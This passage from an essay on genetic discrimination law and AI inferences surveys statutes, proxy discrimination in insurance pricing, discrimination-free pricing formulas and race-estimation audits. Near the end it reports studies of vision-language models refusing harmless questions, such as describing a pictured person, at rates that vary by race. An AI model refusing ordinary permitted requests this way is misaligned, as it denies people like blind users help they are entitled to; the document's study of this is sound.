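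Rud and Uberoi (2025), in *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*, also criticize the Act's reliance on individual consent. Customers who don't know their rights may feel they have to share a test result. And since only the person who took the test has to agree, a father's consent might let an insurer use his result to estimate the risks of his children, who never took the test. They say it is hard to tell whether insurers do this, because underwriting is not transparent.

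Britain's voluntary code for insurers is just as closely tied to testing, because it restricts only the use of predictive genetic test results. It would not restrict an insurer that inferred a high risk of Huntington's disease from an applicant's speech, even for a small policy.

Australia has replaced a similar arrangement with a law. UNSW BusinessThink's *If you get a genetic test* traces the industry's 2019 limits on policy size, described earlier, to a parliamentary inquiry's concern that insurers' use of genetic tests was putting people off genetic research. The limits were part of a moratorium, which the industry extended indefinitely in 2022. The A-GLIMMER research project monitored the moratorium and concluded that it was inadequate because people were still avoiding tests, the limits were too low, and the industry was supervising itself.

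On April 1, 2026, Australia's Parliament banned life insurers from using adverse genetic test results, and the ban took effect on October 8. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) says the ban creates a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an insurer meant to break the law. The offence covers soliciting "protected genetic information" or using it in life insurance underwriting, and it applies to anyone who assists the insurer, which could include a company that runs an AI model for an underwriter. Applicants may still volunteer a result in writing if it doesn't count against them, according to Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026). LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* adds that the government must review the law every five years.

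The new offence is about genetic information, so it does little to protect someone whose risk a model infers from her daily habits. Australia's older Disability Discrimination Act may help her more, because it covers disabilities that may exist in the future and those that somebody attributes to a person. An employer who passed her over because a model predicted she would develop diabetes would find that harder to defend in Australia than in the United States.

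Insurers, however, keep their exception for decisions with an actuarial or other reasonable justification. An insurer relying on a model's estimate would have to meet that standard, and might well do so with good evidence linking step counts to diabetes.

### How epigenetic age escapes the definitions

Insurers have taken an interest in epigenetic clocks, which are a borderline case under these laws. An epigenetic clock is a formula that estimates a person's biological age from methyl groups, chemical tags that attach to DNA or drop off it in fairly regular patterns as people age. The tags affect how active genes are without changing the genetic sequence. If a woman of 50 has the pattern typical of someone of 58, researchers would say she has eight years of "age acceleration", which predicts illness and early death.

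Rud and Uberoi think courts would probably apply Canada's law to such an estimate, because a clock analyzes DNA and the country's Supreme Court has indicated that courts should interpret genetic characteristics broadly. But they think the law's wording leaves room for doubt, because people don't usually use clocks for the purposes its definition mentions, such as predicting a disease or the risk of passing one on.

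GINA defines a genetic test by what the analysis detects, and methyl groups are not genotypes or mutations. An insurer or employer could therefore argue that an epigenetic clock measures marks on the DNA without detecting anything genetic. The same saliva test might count as a genetic test under Canadian law but not under GINA.

Researchers can also estimate biological age from proteins in the blood. Rud and Uberoi say that Canada's Act wouldn't cover these estimates, because they involve no DNA, RNA or chromosomes. GINA's definition includes protein analysis, but only if it detects a genetic change. A model that estimated biological age from a photograph or a week of step counts would need no biological sample. The table compares how the laws' definitions would apply, but not which insurers and employers each law binds.

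| Basis of the age estimate | GINA: genetic test? | Canada: genetic test? | Illinois: biomarker test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl groups on DNA | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Proteins in blood | No | No | Yes |
| Step counts or a photograph | No | No | No |

An insurer could get the same number from any of the three methods, and the reasons for protecting people from its use are nearly the same in each case. People inherit some of their age acceleration and can't control much of the rest. Rud and Uberoi cite evidence that it varies with social background, perhaps because of stress from discrimination or poor housing. An insurer that used age acceleration could charge some groups more for the effects of hardship on their bodies, whether it measured those effects in their DNA or in their walk.

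### Choices facing US states

The law professor Anya Prince and Theresa Eckel, a law student, published a list of guiding questions in *Science* in February 2026 for state legislators who want to close such gaps. They mainly argue that states need clearer and stronger laws against genetic discrimination by life, long-term care and disability insurers, according to a summary by the University of Iowa College of Law (2026).

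The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, was drafting a model act on life insurers' use of genetic information. In a letter to the council, Prince (2025) objected that the draft's definition covered only variants that cause a disease or raise its risk. It would leave out variants that protect against disease, as well as polygenic indexes for behaviors such as smoking or risk-taking, which a life insurer might find just as useful. California's definition has the same limitation.

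Prince also objected to the draft's main rule, which barred insurers from canceling a policy "solely" because of genetic information. An insurer could comply by citing one other reason, and the rule did not cover refusing applicants. She preferred a rule barring insurers from denying coverage or setting premiums based "in whole or in part" on genetic information. That wording matters even more for AI models, which may combine hundreds of facts and seldom rely solely on any one of them.

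The draft's consent rule seemed almost worthless to her, because life insurers don't process applications from people who refuse to release their medical information. Consent to an AI inference would have the same weakness, since an insurer could require applicants to share their fitness data.

Prince suggested that if legislators would not accept a full ban, they could let insurers use genetic results only for very large policies, as several countries do. She thought that merely requiring insurers to have actuarial evidence would not settle the argument. At least nine states already had such a rule for genetic information, and in the previous four years legislators in a third of them had introduced bills to strengthen it.

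A broader definition of genetic testing would still not cover a trait that an AI model infers without a test. GINA's definition, which Prince recommends as a better one, would cover protective variants and behavioral indexes but not step counts. To cover step counts, a state would have to regulate health predictions in general. Life insurers would oppose that much more strongly than a broader definition, since underwriting consists of such predictions.

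### Inferred health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of information based on what it reveals. It calls the sensitive types of data described earlier "special categories". An organization may process such data only under a listed exception, such as the person's explicit consent or the needs of medical care.

Under the regulation's preamble, health data include information about disease risk and a person's future health, "independent of its source". An estimate that the woman will develop diabetes is therefore health data even though it came from a fitness tracker. The regulation's definition of genetic data is closer to the one in American law, since it refers mainly to the analysis of a biological sample, but a prediction about illness counts as health data whether or not it is genetic.

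In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the protection of special-category data to information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. A declaration could name the filer's spouse or partner, and readers could infer the filer's sexual orientation from the name. The court held that publishing such names counts as processing special-category data, because they can reveal a sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

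Two later rulings applied the idea more widely. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company meant to find it out. In 2024 it held that a customer's order for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy is health data, even though the medicines might be for someone else. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by saying its inference was only probable.

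These rulings support protecting conclusions, but they also cover some of the data behind them. That raises Solove's objection again, that nearly everything reveals something sensitive. If a partner's name and a pharmacy order qualify as sensitive data, a year of step counts may too, at least when held by a company that could analyze them. The court has not said how weak the link between data and a sensitive trait must be before the rules stop applying.

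The GDPR restricts these inferences but allows exceptions. A hospital can rely on the exception for medical care, and a woman can consent to an analysis of her own step counts. An employer would find it harder to rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. National law can also create exceptions for insurers. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act lets insurers process health data without consent where underwriting requires it and there is a substantial public interest.

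The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal reasons, so the woman's brother breaks no rule by asking a chatbot whether she seems ill. It does apply to companies that provide the tools for such personal activities. A developer whose model answers him may be processing health data about someone who never agreed to it, although lawyers could argue about whether the developer or the user is responsible for a particular answer. Developers in Europe therefore have a legal reason to decline some questions that users are free to ask.

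### Inferences under California privacy law

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other data to build a profile of someone's traits, such as their characteristics or predispositions. In 2022, the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers who ask to see their data are entitled to see these inferences too, even if the business drew them from public sources. The woman could therefore ask a large retailer whether it had marked her as diabetic.

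The law also lets people limit what businesses do with sensitive information, which includes genetic data and information that a business collects and analyzes about their health. This right applies only when a business handles the information to infer characteristics about a person. It wouldn't cover a fitness company that stored step counts just to display them on a chart, but it would if the company analyzed them for signs of illness.

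A rule based on purpose avoids the European approach's problem of treating all data as sensitive, but outsiders can't easily see why a company analyzes its data. The law also leaves most of the work to consumers, who have to ask for the inferences a business has made about them or tell it to limit their use. It exempts data covered by the federal law on financial privacy, which includes much of what insurers hold about their customers.

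### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some biometric categorization since February 2025. Nobody may market or use an AI system that sorts individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, their religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union.

The list leaves out health and genetic traits. An employer who used a model to sort photographs of staff by race would probably break this rule, but one who used it to look for signs of illness would not. The ban also applies only to biometric data, so it doesn't cover a model that infers race from someone's posts. The Act generally classifies a system as high-risk if it uses biometric data to infer other sensitive traits, such as health. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet extra requirements.

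Two other high-risk categories are defined by the decision a system is used for. One covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and the other includes decisions about promotion and dismissal. If an insurer or employer used a system designed for such a decision, the high-risk rules would apply whether it analyzed genes, step counts or social media posts. Its developer would have to manage risks, check data quality, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. An insurer would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people affected could ask for an explanation of the decision.

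The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed delay did not affect the ban on biometric categorization.

The package also proposed a change to the GDPR for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite its developer's efforts to keep them out. If removing the data would take disproportionate effort, the developer could leave them in but would have to prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. This would be close to a legal duty to refuse, but it would apply to sensitive data already in the system, whereas a model can infer an illness from data that nobody thought sensitive.

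Even when the high-risk rules apply, they don't specify which predictions an insurer may use. A life insurer could document its model, test it carefully and still charge the woman more because of her steps. The Act would make the inference easier to inspect and challenge, but whether the price was allowed would depend on other laws.

### Which dividing lines still work

These laws distinguish permitted from forbidden uses in several ways. The table shows how well each distinction works when a model infers a trait without a genetic test.

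| Dividing line | Example | Does it work for inferred traits? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone analyzed genetic material | Canada, California's AB 1798 | No |
| Whether someone analyzed a bodily sample | Illinois's biomarker tests | No, though it covers blood proteins |
| Whether a relative has been ill | GINA | Only for estimates that reveal a relative's illness |
| Whether the illness is present or future | GINA, the ADA | Poorly, because ordinary forecasts can fall between the two laws |
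| What the information reveals | GDPR, bans on pricing by ancestry | Yes, but its reach can be hard to limit |
| Whether the purpose is to infer a trait | California's privacy law | Yes, if someone can prove the purpose |
| What decision the estimate informs | EU AI Act | Yes, though the Act regulates the decision without banning the estimate |
| Whether the factor is on a permitted list | Affordable Care Act | Yes |

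Limits on policy size, like Britain's, could work too, but only if lawmakers applied them to more than test results.

The most promising rules depend on both what an estimate reveals and the decision it is used for. For example, a legislature could forbid employers to consider any estimate of a worker's future illness, whatever data it came from. This would close the gap between GINA and the ADA, and few employers could claim to need such forecasts. Exceptions for real safety risks, such as a pilot likely to have a seizure, would be fairly easy to write.

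Life insurance is harder to regulate because insurers use weight, smoking and blood pressure to predict illness and death, so a ban on every health prediction would abolish underwriting. Restrictions on genetic tests have lasted partly because they let lawmakers rule out one kind of prediction and leave the rest of the business alone. A list of permitted information would be a better compromise. Regulators could let life insurers ask about smoking, weight and diagnosed illness, and require approval before they added anything else, including an AI model's estimates. Insurers would keep the information they have long relied on, and nobody would have to decide whether DNA methylation or step counts are genetic information.

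## Whether banning an attribute works when its proxies remain

Most bans on genetic discrimination leave insurers free to use anything the ban doesn't name. An insurer can delete every genetic test result from its files, train a pricing model on its other customer data, and still charge carriers of a disease gene more, without anyone at the company intending or knowing it.

### How a model finds proxies by itself

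Banks and insurers once used proxies on purpose. After laws in the mid-twentieth century forbade them to discriminate by race, many refused to serve neighborhoods where most residents were Black, a practice known as redlining. The proxy was easy to recognize, and investigators could look for a motive.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that machine learning makes unintentional proxy discrimination common. A pricing model learns from past customers by finding whatever correlates with high claims, without a theory of why some people cost more. If carriers of a disease gene cost more and the insurer withholds their test results from the model, training will give weight to anything that tends to identify carriers, because it improves the model's predictions.

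Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group for improving Black Americans' access to BRCA testing. Members are more likely than most people to have relatives with BRCA-related cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. The higher price may also fall mainly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this is proxy discrimination by race. They use the term only when a practice is useful to the company at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer accounted for genetic risk, but it would predict them just as well after accounting for race. The effect on Black customers is a disparate impact, a wider category that covers any neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others.

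### A shopping pattern that reveals a gene

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people. A hundred of them carry a disease gene and cost an average of $3,000 a year, while the other 900 average $1,000. The insurer cannot legally use genetic results, but it has shopping records, and its model finds a pattern shared by 200 customers. Thirty percent of those 200 carry the gene, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. The shopping pattern has no effect on anyone's health.

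If the insurer prices on the pattern alone, customers who have it pay

$$0.30\times \$3{,}000+0.70\times \$1{,}000=\$1{,}600$$

and everyone else pays

$$0.05\times \$3{,}000+0.95\times \$1{,}000=\$1{,}100.$$

The table compares these prices with the flat price of $1,200 that the insurer would charge if it knew nothing about anyone.

| Customers | Number | Expected cost | Price using the pattern | Flat price |
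|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the pattern | 60 | $3,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Non-carriers with the pattern | 140 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Carriers without the pattern | 40 | $3,000 | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| Non-carriers without the pattern | 760 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,200 |

Carriers now pay $1,400 on average and non-carriers about $1,178, a difference of $222. With genetic results, the insurer would have charged carriers $2,000 more, so pricing by shopping pattern restores about 11 percent of the difference that the ban removed. The 140 non-carriers who shop like carriers have the best reason to complain, because they pay $600 more than they cost the insurer.

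A single shopping pattern is a weak proxy, but a model can combine many. Suppose that shopping, location and browsing data together pick out 100 customers, 90 of whom are carriers. Those customers would pay $2,800 and everyone else about $1,022. Carriers would then pay about $1,580 more than non-carriers on average, which is 79 percent of the original difference. In general, the share that a proxy restores is

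$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(P(\text{carrier}\mid x)\big)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $x$ is the data the insurer may use, $p$ is the share of customers who are carriers, and the variance is taken across customers. The result is 0 if the data reveal nothing about who is a carrier and 1 if they identify every carrier.

Lawmakers can ban the obvious proxies too, as GINA does with family history and visits to genetic counselors. Prince and Schwarcz think this works against people looking for a loophole but does little to stop a model, which will find less obvious proxies that may be only slightly less accurate. People with a harmful BRCA variant might be identifiable only from a combination of where they go, what they read online and what they buy, so an examiner reading the list of inputs would see nothing about genes.

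### Why disease genes are the hardest case

More data can sometimes make a proxy unnecessary. Suppose an employer needs tall workers but doesn't know applicants' heights. Its model might use their Netflix viewing to infer their sex, because men are taller on average. If the employer adds heights to the data, the model no longer needs to infer sex. Similarly, sex predicts car insurance claims because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, but insurers could measure careful driving more directly with sensors that record sudden braking.

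Nothing predicts who will develop Huntington's disease better than the mutation that causes it, so an insurer barred from using the mutation can't replace it with a more relevant fact. Extra data only give the insurer's model more ways to find carriers, such as visits to a support group's website. Prince and Schwarcz therefore call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law bans the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data can capture its predictive power more directly.

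The claim that a model will learn proxies for a banned attribute is too strong for rare genes. A model can only learn a proxy if its training data include enough carriers, and an insurer with 100,000 customers would have only about ten carriers of a mutation found in one person in 10,000. A model could learn very little from ten people's shopping, especially if most of them were still healthy and had made no claims. The claim is more convincing for common risks, such as a high polygenic index for heart disease.

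Insurers might reply that an accurate price is acceptable if it uses only legal data. Prince and Schwarcz answer that a law against accurate predictions exists to prevent an outcome, such as carriers being unable to afford insurance, and the outcome is the same however the insurer arrived at its price. Proxies can also discourage useful behavior, for example if women leave a BRCA group because membership raises their premiums. An insurer could fairly say that some legislatures meant to ban only the use of test results, not other health information. But that defends asking about blood pressure better than it defends using the shopping pattern, which helps the insurer only by identifying carriers.

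### Averaging the attribute out of the price

Insurers can remove a proxy's effect without finding and deleting every proxy. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, start with $\mu(x,d)$, the expected cost of a customer with permitted data $x$ and forbidden attribute $d$. An insurer that simply ignores the attribute charges

$$\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

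which they call the "unawareness price". The proxy enters through $P(d\mid x)$, the chance that a customer with those data has the attribute. In the shopping example, this is 30 percent for carrier status among people with the pattern and 5 percent among the rest. The discrimination-free price uses the rate for all customers instead:

$$h(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d)$$

Since 10 percent of all customers are carriers, everyone pays $0.10\times \$3{,}000+0.90\times \$1{,}000=\$1{,}200$, with or without the pattern.

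The formula keeps any predictive power that doesn't come from the gene. Suppose people with the shopping pattern also buy cigarettes, and smoking adds $200 to their costs whether or not they are carriers. An insurer that ignored carrier status would charge them $1,800 and everyone else $1,100. The formula gives $1,400 and $1,200, so smokers pay the extra $200 for smoking but not the other $500, which came from their higher rate of carriers.

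Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health insurance data in which women make more claims than men and most smokers are women. If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker. The formula gives 0.200 and 0.184. About 70 percent of the apparent effect of smoking came from the difference in claims between women and men.

The same research group also found proxy discrimination in a real car insurance portfolio. According to City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

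The new prices don't always add up to the insurer's total costs. In the smoking data, they would cover about 110.8 claims when customers made 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3 percent in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8 percent. The formula can also fail for lack of data. If every member of a patients' group is a carrier, the insurer can't estimate what a non-carrier in the group would cost. The simplest solution is to stop using group membership to set prices.

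A discrimination-free price can still leave one group paying more on average. In the version with cigarettes, carriers pay $1,320 and non-carriers about $1,231, because more of the carriers smoke. The formula removes proxy discrimination but not disparate impact. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by the same researchers, gives an example in which the standard price fails the three most popular tests of fairness between groups. Anyone who wants equal average prices therefore needs a different method and must accept that some people will no longer pay for risks such as smoking.

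### The formula needs the forbidden data

To calculate $\mu(x,d)$, the insurer has to know how much it costs to insure carriers and non-carriers separately. It needs the carrier status of the people whose records trained the model, but it doesn't need to test new applicants, because the final price depends only on permitted data. An insurer that has obeyed a ban on collecting genetic results doesn't have this information. Customers who had volunteered a result would be an unusual sample, since people often take genetic tests because a relative is ill.

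Prince and Schwarcz recommend considering a similar method, which the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011, but they list several dangers. An insurer that measures the predictive power of a forbidden trait may be tempted to use that trait. Regulators may lack the expertise to check the calculation. A law requiring companies to use race in their models, even to cancel its effects, could face a constitutional challenge.

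However, insurers may not need to know any individual's status. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the use of sensitive data altered to protect privacy. Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how this can work. Each customer secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and say "carrier" or "not a carrier" according to the second coin. If 10 percent are carriers, about 30 percent will say they are: 5 percent truthfully and 25 percent because of the coins. The insurer can work backward from 30 percent to 10 percent without knowing whether any particular answer was true. It can estimate the share of carriers among customers with high claims and those with low claims in the same way. But it needs many more customers for a reliable estimate than if everyone answered truthfully.

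A regulator could avoid sensitive data by asking insurers to explain why a variable should affect claims. In 2019 New York's insurance regulator warned life insurers that using outside data could be unfair discrimination if they couldn't show a causal link to mortality. Prince and Schwarcz apply the idea to a model that sets prices from photographs. An insurer could justify using stained teeth because they suggest smoking, which shortens lives, but it couldn't plausibly explain how a hairstyle affects mortality.

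This requirement would probably rule out the shopping pattern. But a variable with a causal link to the outcome can still act as a proxy, contrary to what Prince and Schwarcz claim. As Lindholm and colleagues point out, diabetes directly raises medical costs and is also more common in some ethnic groups, so a model can use it both as a cause of costs and as a proxy for ethnicity. A causal explanation doesn't show how much of the price comes from each use.

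### Estimating race from names and addresses

Auditors who look for racial discrimination face the same shortage of data. Most US states forbid insurers from collecting information about race, so an auditor usually has to estimate which customers are Black to find out whether a company treats them worse.

A common method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then adjusts for how common the person's first name and location are in each group:

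$$P(r\mid s,f,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(f\mid r)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(f\mid r')\,P(g\mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is race, $s$ is surname, $f$ is first name and $g$ is location. As a simplified example with two groups, suppose that 40 percent of people with a particular woman's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that her first name is equally common in both groups. If a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her neighborhood, the odds that she is Black are $0.4\times4$ to $0.6\times1$, which is a probability of about 73 percent.

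BIFSG infers race from proxies such as surname and address, and a company that wanted to avoid Black customers could use the same calculation as an auditor checking for discrimination. A model that refuses every request to estimate race or ancestry would therefore refuse the auditor too. The auditor could still run BIFSG with statistical software, but would lose the model's help with photographs or written applications, for which no simple formula exists. The refusal also wouldn't prevent proxy discrimination, since an insurer can ask a model which applicants will cost most without mentioning race or genes.

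### Colorado's tests for insurers

Colorado has gone furthest toward making insurers run such audits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other listed traits, which don't include genetic status.

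The Colorado Division of Insurance's September 2023 draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, set out how life insurers would test for racial discrimination. It covered insurers using data such as credit scores, shopping habits, social media activity or readings from connected devices, which would include most fitness trackers. These insurers would use BIFSG to sort applicants into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white. They would then compare the groups' rejection rates and could adjust for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy.

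Under the draft, the insurer would have to look for the cause if a minority group's approval rate differed from the white rate by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. A similar threshold of 5 percent applied to premiums. The insurer would run two regressions on its own decisions, one with estimated race and one without. If adding race changed the weight of any outside variable, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer would have to fix the problem.

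This last step has a serious flaw, which appears in the shopping example if carrier status replaces race. The insurer charges exactly $1,100, plus $500 for anyone with the pattern. A regression on premiums gives the pattern a weight of $500, and adding carrier status doesn't change that weight because the pattern already explains the whole price, so the test would clear the pattern even though it is a pure proxy. A regression on claims would catch it, since adding carrier status would cut the pattern's weight from $500 to zero. The draft could also flag harmless variables, because adding race to a regression on real data will often change other weights slightly by chance, and the draft set no minimum size for a change to count.

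The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's aim but sent the insurance commissioner suggestions about the design of the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state's insurance division had still not adopted any testing standards when it reissued its guidance on June 10, 2026, and that it continued to excuse insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports.

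Other parts of Colorado's program are in force. In October 2025, the state extended its governance rule from life insurers to car and health insurers, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The rule requires insurers to have a system for determining whether outside data and models may discriminate by race, but the state hasn't told them how to measure that discrimination.

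Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that the state had proposed continuing tests of insurers' AI and ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems.

### Inferring attributes for fairness checks in Europe

European law restricts checks for discrimination as well as insurers' pricing. Under the court rulings described earlier, a guess at someone's ethnicity from their surname may well be special-category data, even if the guess is wrong. A company that wants to check its prices for ethnic discrimination therefore needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data. It could ask customers for explicit consent, but the check could then miss discrimination against those who refuse, who may differ from those who agree.

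The EU AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also have to limit access, keep the data from other organizations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

It is less clear whether developers may also infer the data. Supporters of inference can point out that the GDPR defines processing very broadly, so permission to process ethnicity data should include permission to estimate it, and that estimates spare customers a sensitive question. Opponents can reply that an estimate creates a sensitive record about someone who chose not to disclose anything, and that an error-filled process is hardly "strictly necessary" if the company could have asked. This last argument is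 stronger when a company deals directly with its customers and can run a voluntary survey, and weaker for old records, where nobody can go back and ask.

The exception also does not cover insurers that use a system someone else developed, though they are often best placed to see how it treats customers. The Digital Omnibus proposal would have extended the exception to these insurers and to AI systems outside the high-risk categories. An exception of this kind could in principle let an insurer collect the data it needs for discrimination-free pricing, because special-category data include health and genetic data.

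### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the main legal reason to measure outcomes by race has been disparate-impact liability, which the Supreme Court recognized in a 1971 employment case. A worker first shows that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the rule serves a business need, and the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory way of meeting that need.

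The federal government has been abandoning this approach. Shepardson (2026), in *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing laws against practices that have discriminatory effects, often unintentionally. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department said the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on disparate impact was wrong because it ignored employers' intentions. The next day, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules and would act only against intentional discrimination. Critics say disparate-impact liability discourages decisions based on merit and makes any unequal outcome evidence of wrongdoing.

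The retreat matters a great deal for proxy discrimination that involves no intent, but the old rules were a poor remedy for it. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a company can easily show a business need for a model that predicts its costs, because a good proxy does predict them. They also doubt that a plaintiff could find an equally effective alternative. Discrimination-free pricing is an obvious candidate, but it predicts claims less accurately, so a company could say it doesn't meet the same need.

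The rules also never covered most cases involving health and genes. GINA expressly excludes disparate-impact claims, and state insurance laws generally don't allow them. A carrier of a genetic variant who paid more because of her shopping had little chance of winning such a case before 2025.

The more practical loss may be companies' incentive to check their models for proxy discrimination. A company that could face a disparate-impact claim has a reason to check before a plaintiff does. If it is liable only for intentional discrimination, it may prefer not to know, since continuing to use a model after finding proxy discrimination could suggest intent. Correcting the problem could also seem riskier than ignoring it, because the correction uses race explicitly. State rules like Colorado's would then become more important, since they could require companies to check.

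### Objections to guessing people's race

People can reasonably object to an audit that guesses their race, even if its purpose is to protect them. The guess may be wrong, and errors can hide discrimination. Suppose an insurer rejects 17 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white ones, and its auditor guesses each applicant's race from their name and address. If 30 percent of the people labeled Black are white, and 5 percent of those labeled white are Black, the measured rejection rates will be about 14.9 and 10.4 percent. The measured gap will be about 4.5 points instead of seven, which is below the threshold in Colorado's draft.

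That calculation assumes that labeling mistakes are unrelated to how the insurer treats people, which may be false. BIFSG is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods. If those applicants are richer and the insurer rejects them less often, the Black applicants BIFSG labels correctly will have a higher rejection rate than Black applicants as a whole. The audit could then exaggerate the gap. An auditor can reduce the problem by working with probabilities instead of assigning each person to the most likely group, and by checking a sample against people's own answers, but neither step guarantees the right result.

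Colorado's four categories omit Native Americans and people of mixed descent, so the tests couldn't detect discrimination against either group. The broad label "Asian" could also hide unfair treatment of one group within it if the insurer treated the others well. Surnames can be misleading evidence of ancestry because they can come from a spouse or an adoptive parent.

Other objections would apply even if the guesses were perfect. Someone who leaves a question about race blank may feel insulted to learn that a company filled it in. A company could also use a file of estimated races for redlining. Auditors can partly address these objections by keeping the estimates away from the people who set prices, reporting only group totals and deleting the file afterward. An auditor isn't trying to learn any particular person's race, unlike the employer who wants to know whether one woman has diabetes.

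Asking people is usually better than guessing. American law requires most mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, sex and income, and researchers have used the published data to find redlining. Insurance regulators could require something similar but have the answers sent to an independent body instead of the insurer. For genetic traits, asking or testing volunteers is the only realistic choice, because an auditor can't tell from a surname who carries a disease gene. An auditor who relied on a model's guesses from shopping or step counts would only be checking one set of proxies against another.

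## Whether models can be made to refuse

An insurer that deletes genetic results from its files can still end up with a pricing model that identifies carriers of a genetic variant from other data. A developer that tells a chatbot not to infer illnesses has a similar problem, because an inferred illness may affect the chatbot's answers without being mentioned in them.

Suppose the woman with the fitness tracker asks a chatbot for a training plan, and the developer has a rule against inferring diabetes. At a minimum, the model must not say that she probably has it. The rule might also forbid the model to act on the estimate, for instance by leaving sugary snacks out of her plan without saying why. A stricter rule would forbid it to form the estimate at all. The strictest would require a model that is unable to form the estimate for any user. Developers can already stop models from stating such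 inferences much of the time, but they have had far less success in meeting the stricter requirements.

### Not stating an inference

Leading models often decline direct questions about people in photographs. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts from each of four tests in which models guess things like a pictured person's job or personality. GPT-5 declined 49 to 97 percent of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 81 to 100 percent.

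*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found similar refusals in two image models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. Both models consistently declined to say whether the person was gay or straight when shown each of 150 AI-generated faces. When shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, they declined more than nine times in ten.

But a model can also refuse questions it should answer. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) asked six models ten questions about pictures of Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white people. None of the questions mentioned race. Six were about appearance or setting, such as "Describe this person", and four invited guesses about character. Four of the models refused no more than 2.2 percent of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 35 percent of questions about Black people and 51 percent of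 those about Asian people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rates ranged from 49 percent for Middle Eastern people to 65 percent for Asian people.

Many of these refusals protected nobody. For example, a blind man who asks what someone in a photograph is wearing loses useful information when a model refuses, with no benefit to the person pictured. The answers that models did give varied in how careful they were. When Liao and colleagues asked about the positive qualities of a Black person in a picture, InternVL2 produced a warning that personality can't be inferred from an image, while LLaVA-NeXT described the person's features in evaluative terms. Both responses count as answers, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model's answers are careless.

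All six models are old and most are small, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. Liao and colleagues also used only ten generated pictures per group, although the gaps persisted when they repeated the test with ten real photographs per group.

Uneven refusals can reveal the attribute they are supposed to protect. Suppose someone shows Qwen2-VL equal numbers of pictures of Asian and Black people, and it refuses a question about one of them. The chance that the picture shows an Asian person is then

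$$\frac{0.508}{0.508+0.354}\approx 59\%.$$

That is a weak clue, but a model that refused only when it detected an illness would provide a very strong one.

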